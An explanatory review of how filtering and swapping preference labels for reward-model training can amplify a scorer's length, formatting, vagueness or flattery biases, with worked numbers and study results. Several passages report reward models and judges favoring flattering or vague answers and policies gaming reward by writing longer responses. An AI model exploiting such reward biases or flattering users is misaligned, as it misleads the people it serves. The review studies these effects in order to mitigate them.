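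Skywork-Reward-V2 models performed much worse on prompts that the verified labels may not cover. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested them on 291 pairs of answers to people's own questions, where one answer used stored memories about the person and the other didn't. In every pair, the person had strongly preferred one answer. The models predicted that preference only 58.8% of the time on average, close to the result of always choosing the type of answer that people preferred more often. A small model trained on this kind of judgment reached 72.8%. The best possible score is probably well below 100%, since people who repeated such judgments later often changed their minds.

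Creative writing is another likely gap, since it makes up only about 4% of the Skywork data. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), reward models that output a single score, as Skywork's do, averaged 52.7% accuracy on pairs of creative and persuasive texts that didn't differ in grammar, factual accuracy or length. That average doesn't measure Skywork-Reward-V2. But Skywork's annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, so their labels offer the least guidance on matters of taste. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss minority preferences.

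### What other developers do with disputed pairs

For UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues instead used one independent reward model and deleted the pairs where its scores contradicted the labels. INF-ORM's developers had GPT-4o rate how much better each chosen response was than the rejected one, and gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference. This reduces the influence of doubtful labels without swapping any, provided that GPT-4o rates the difference between the responses in those pairs as small.

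*RightDiff* (2026) instead uses disputed pairs to train a reward model that explains its judgments. Its developers collected about 109,000 pairs from public datasets, including Skywork's earlier collection, and trained a first version on 50,000 of them. That version then judged further pairs eight times each. For reinforcement learning, they selected 5,000 pairs that it had judged correctly two to six times.

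This leaves out the easiest pairs and the pairs where the model almost always contradicts the label. The second group probably includes both wrong labels and hard pairs.

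## Whether filtering reinforces the scorer's biases

A scorer biased toward long answers will contradict many labels that correctly favor short ones. If developers delete or swap those labels, long answers win more often in the cleaned data. The next reward model is trained on that data and may then serve as the scorer for another dataset.

### A length bias in 1,000 pairs

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and the better response is the longer one in half of them. Annotators mislabel 20% of the pairs in each half. The scorer is right on 95% of the pairs where the longer response is better but on only 65% of the others, and its mistakes are independent of the annotators'.

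The scorer's rankings then match 680 labels and contradict 320. Of those 320 labels, 160 are correct, and in 140 of those 160 pairs the shorter response is better.

| Treatment | Pairs | Correct labels | Labels favoring the longer response | Wrong labels favoring longer | Wrong labels favoring shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80% | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Delete the disputed pairs | 680 | 94% | 61% | 35 | 5 |
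| Swap the disputed labels | 1,000 | 80% | 65% | 175 | 25 |

Deletion makes the labels much more accurate, but 35 of the 40 remaining errors favor the longer response. Swapping leaves as many errors as before, but the annotators' mistakes had partly canceled out, whereas the new ones consistently favor longer responses.

After the swap, every label matches the scorer's ranking. A new reward model that learned these labels perfectly would rank every pair as labeled, so a second round of cleaning would flag nothing, even though 200 labels are wrong.

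Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model whose only input was length would score the longer response 0.45 higher after deletion and 0.62 higher after swapping, compared with no difference on the original labels. Length is less useful to a model that can also use content. Deletion even raises label accuracy on pairs where the shorter response is better, from 80% to 88%, so such a model could be less biased than the scorer. Whether the bias grows therefore depends on how much reward models amplify an imbalance in their training data.

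### Biases in real scorers

Real datasets are usually skewed toward longer responses before any filtering. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 common preference datasets and found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones. In the reward-model training data that *RRM* (2024) examined, the chosen response was longer in about 60% of pairs. A longer answer may contain more useful information, so this skew isn't necessarily a labeling problem.

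Reward models can turn a mild imbalance in their training data into a strong preference. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack derives its preferences from upvotes on a technical forum, and RLCD uses synthetic conversations. They then used each model to score eight responses to the same prompt and measured how closely the scores correlated with length.

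| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer response was chosen | Correlation between length and score |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 |

Language models trained with these scores wrote longer answers. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores among responses of similar length. But the direction of the length bias depends on the data. A reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs slightly favored shorter responses, probably because refusals are short.

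A correlation can't show that length itself raises the score, because longer answers may also be better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated five features by rewriting responses: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and did the following:

1. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature and leave the rest unchanged.
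2. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Both versions had now gone through a rewrite, so side effects of rewriting should affect them about equally.
3. Three people compared the two versions, and the majority set the human preference.
4. Four reward models and three commercial language-model judges compared the same versions.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. They disagreed more than 50% of the time for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time for list formatting. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people mostly agreed, so a preference for lists is not always a bias that developers should remove.

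The 39.4% conflict rate comes from pairs whose two versions have nearly the same content, so many comparisons are close, and the scoring formula counts a human tie as a vote against the exaggerated version. The figure therefore isn't an error rate for ordinary pairs. But guessing would conflict with people's preferences about 50% of the time, so the reward models were only modestly better than guessing on these pairs.

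Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one response used jargon, it was labeled the better one 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for list formatting. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with the reward models'. This again suggests that training can magnify small imbalances, although the imbalance for lists wasn't small.

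All four reward models had learned from Skywork's earlier 80,000-pair collection, as had the two older models whose label swaps people often rejected.

### Which labels a biased margin disputes

Singhal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a margin filter would delete correct labels for short answers. They trained reward models for five passes, averaged each pair's margin over the last four, and grouped pairs with similar averages. They then checked how often the chosen response was the longer one in each group.

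The share of pairs in which the chosen response was longer rose steadily with the margin. Among pairs with strongly negative margins, the chosen response was usually the shorter one, so a filter that deletes the lowest margins would mostly delete labels that favor short answers. Singhal and colleagues treat these pairs as confident errors that the model made by relying on length. They did not check the labels independently, so the longer response may have been better in some of these pairs.

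The pairs with the highest margins, which small-loss selection keeps, mostly had longer chosen responses. Singhal and colleagues tried the reverse, training new reward models on roughly the half of the data with low-confidence predictions. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. This fits the idea that models learn the length bias from easy pairs. But accuracy also fell, by 10.5 points on Stack and about 3 on the other two datasets, so removing the easy pairs also removed useful information.

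Tests of cleaning methods rarely measure bias before and after cleaning. Liu and colleagues asked whether Skywork's second filtering stage amplifies systematic biases and concluded that it reduces them. Their evidence is how often people agreed with the kept and swapped labels, but that rate doesn't show whether the labels people disagreed with favor long or heavily formatted answers.

Their eight rounds of filtering without human-labeled examples are the closest thing to a test of whether filtering reinforces the scorer's biases. Benchmark scores still rose, so repeated filtering didn't make performance collapse, but an average score can hide a growing style bias. In the patterning experiment by Wang and colleagues, overall accuracy on RM-Bench barely changed even though the model's style bias fell sharply.

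### Minority preferences

If 70% of people prefer a blunt answer and 30% a gentle one, a reward model that fits all the labels gives the blunt answer a margin of 0.85. If a scorer that has learned the majority's preference filters out the minority's labels, all the remaining labels favor the blunt answer, and nothing in the data limits how large the margin can grow.

The blunt answer ranks first with or without filtering, so a reward model that gives each response a single score can't satisfy both groups. But filtering removes the evidence that opinion was divided, which developers would need to adapt answers to different users. It can also remove good labels on other prompts. If most people want a gentle answer to a question about grief, a scorer that prefers bluntness everywhere may flag the majority's labels as suspect.

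Yeh and Li acknowledge a risk that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, but they don't report that it does. Liu and colleagues list near ties, subjective tasks and conflicts between annotator groups among the causes of inconsistent preferences. Their method corrects or down-weights labels from such conflicts when they contradict the reward model trained on verified labels. About a quarter of their pairs are subjective, so this could affect millions of labels.

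Filtering these conflicts may also help the reward model. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues noticed that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on surface features such as text format. Having a language model write out what each pair's user wants seemed to help avoid this without deleting either side. They give no figures and call both observations under-studied.

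### Removing inconsistent annotators

A filter can also shift the labels without using a reward model. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many recorded preferences don't reflect stable opinions. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harmfulness rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

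They studied the effect of such inconsistency in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. To measure inconsistency, they grouped prompts by type of harm and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a group. They divided this by the variation expected if the prompts had been grouped at random. People with below-median inconsistency gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest.

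The abstract reports that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by over 13 points. But the 13 points are the difference in mean rating between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

In the test of label changes described in the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 labels, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The 17 labels would be 18.6% of the dataset only if it had about 91 prompts. If it has about 150, the 18.6% matches the two counts added together, and removing inconsistent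 annotators changed only about 11% of the labels. They report no comparison with a random half of the annotators, which would show how many labels change just because the group is smaller.

The changed labels are not necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret high variation as a sign of weak or absent opinions, but it can also come from careful distinctions. Someone who thinks a security researcher's question is harmless and a request for malware is dangerous will give varied ratings within the same type of harm, while someone who rates everything about hacking at 100 will look consistent. The filter may therefore remove people who pay attention to details as well as those who answer carelessly.

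In either case, the rule removes the more permissive half of the annotators, even though permissiveness isn't one of its criteria. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so checking that each demographic group is still represented wouldn't reveal the shift. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtering improves reward models.

### Balancing what the filter deletes

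Developers can restore the original balance after filtering. In the worked example, this means deleting another 150 pairs whose labels favor the longer response, about 137 of which are correctly labeled. The remaining 530 pairs are split evenly between labels favoring the longer response and labels favoring the shorter one. About 95% of the labels are correct, but roughly 22 of the 27 errors still favor the longer response. Setting a separate cutoff for each group, so that both lose the same share of their pairs, would keep the balance without this extra deletion.

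Singhal and colleagues tested a more thorough version on unfiltered data. For each difference in length, they deleted pairs until the longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often, then trained new reward models.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, balanced | Length correlation, all data | Length correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
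| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Some loss of accuracy is expected, because longer responses also win more often in the test data. But the balanced WebGPT model scored below the 55.7% it would have got by always choosing the longer response, so it had learned very little about content. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the bias.

On Stack, by contrast, balancing worked well. A language model trained with the balanced reward model won 57% of its comparisons with one trained with the standard reward model, and its answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. On RLCD, the balanced version won only 44%. An equal split is also the wrong target if the longer response really is better more often.

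Adding pairs was less harmful to accuracy. Singhal and colleagues took responses from the dataset and labeled each one as better than a response to a different prompt. Length is a poor clue to which response belongs to the prompt. The correlation between length and score fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

### Committees and verified labels

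A committee of scorers reduces the damage if its members make different mistakes. Suppose six scorers have the length bias from the example but otherwise err independently, and developers delete every label that at least four reject. The filter then removes about 47 correct labels favoring the shorter response, instead of 140, and almost none favoring the longer one. Labels favoring the longer response make up 55% of the remaining data, compared with 61% for one scorer.

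Models from different companies may still make similar mistakes. The three language-model judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but as a group they too favored vague and flattering answers more than people did. Liu and colleagues also noticed strong biases in individual language models' labels, particularly on questions with several acceptable answers or none.

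Verified human labels provide a check from outside the loop, and results on RM-Bench suggest they can reduce style bias. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's earlier 80,000 pairs, the model averaged 66.9% on the benchmark and 42.4% on the Hard questions, where the wrong answer has the richer style. The same base model averaged 86.1% when Liu and colleagues trained it on their curated data, so it must have scored at least 58% on the Hard questions, even if it got every Easy and Normal question right. Their Llama 3.1 8B model trained with swapped pairs averaged 96.0%, which implies at least 88% on the Hard questions.

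These models had also seen far more data, and the doubts about benchmark overlap apply too. Still, the results are evidence that filtering and swapping don't always strengthen a style bias. But human verification can't remove a preference that the verifiers share.

### Correcting the scorer before it filters

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) warns that a scorer's length bias would corrupt the selection of training pairs. It tries to remove this bias before selection by training the scorer on a sample balanced by length and adding a length penalty to the scorer's loss.

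Bharadwaj and colleagues instead fine-tune the reward model on new pairs that work against each bias. They take a pair in which neither response has the feature behind the bias, have a language model add it to the rejected response, and leave the chosen response unchanged. This lowered the average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in RewardBench scores. The rate fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose by 4.7 points for list formatting and 3.8 for flattery, because the reward models' preference for these features was no stronger than people's before fine-tuning. The method also relies on the original labels, so a mislabeled pair produces another mislabeled pair.

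Both approaches can correct only the biases that developers already know about. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one response above another. It tests each reason by adding the behavior the reason describes to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The reason passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

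The reward models tested by He and colleagues included FsfairX, which Djuhera and colleagues used to audit five datasets. Even after training, at most 48% of the proposed reasons passed both tests for this model, compared with 36% of those proposed by GPT-4o. The method can therefore suggest biases to investigate, but someone still has to decide which are unrelated to quality. According to He and colleagues, fine-tuning reward models on pairs aimed at the biases they found made the models more robust on tests of reward hacking.

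### Judges with the same bias

A judge that shares the scorer's bias can make a harmful filter look successful. In the worked example, a judge that made the same mistakes as the scorer would reject all 320 disputed labels, although only 160 are wrong. A judge that had the same bias but made its mistakes independently would still reject 57% of them.

Filtering the test data has a similar effect. A reward model that always picks the longer response agrees with 50% of the original labels. If developers clean the test set with the same scorer, the same model agrees with 61% of the labels after they delete the suspect pairs, or 65% after they swap those pairs' labels instead.

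Researchers often use language-model judges to evaluate filters based on reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that both the judges and reward models favor vague answers more than people do. The judges also preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split. If a filter made a language model vaguer or more flattering, the judges could rate the change as an improvement.

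Singhal and colleagues showed how little a win rate can reveal about what a reward model has learned. They replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only a target length, then had simulated annotators built from OpenAI models compare the resulting model's outputs with the starting model's.

| Dataset | Win rate with the learned reward model | Win rate with the length formula |
|---|---|---|
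| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

Length alone doesn't explain the judges' preferences, though. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer answers than training with the length formula did, but won only 48% of comparisons. Training with the formula must have changed something else the judges liked, perhaps how descriptive the answers were.

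*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) measures accuracy separately on pairs whose chosen response is longer and on pairs whose chosen response is shorter, a simple check that doesn't depend on a judge. In the worked example, the scorer agrees with 83% of the first group's labels and 53% of the second's. This gap can be measured before any pairs are deleted and without knowing which labels are wrong. It doesn't prove that the scorer is biased, because annotators who wrongly favored short answers would produce a similar gap. Having people judge a small sample from each group, without seeing the recorded labels, could help distinguish scorer bias from annotator error.
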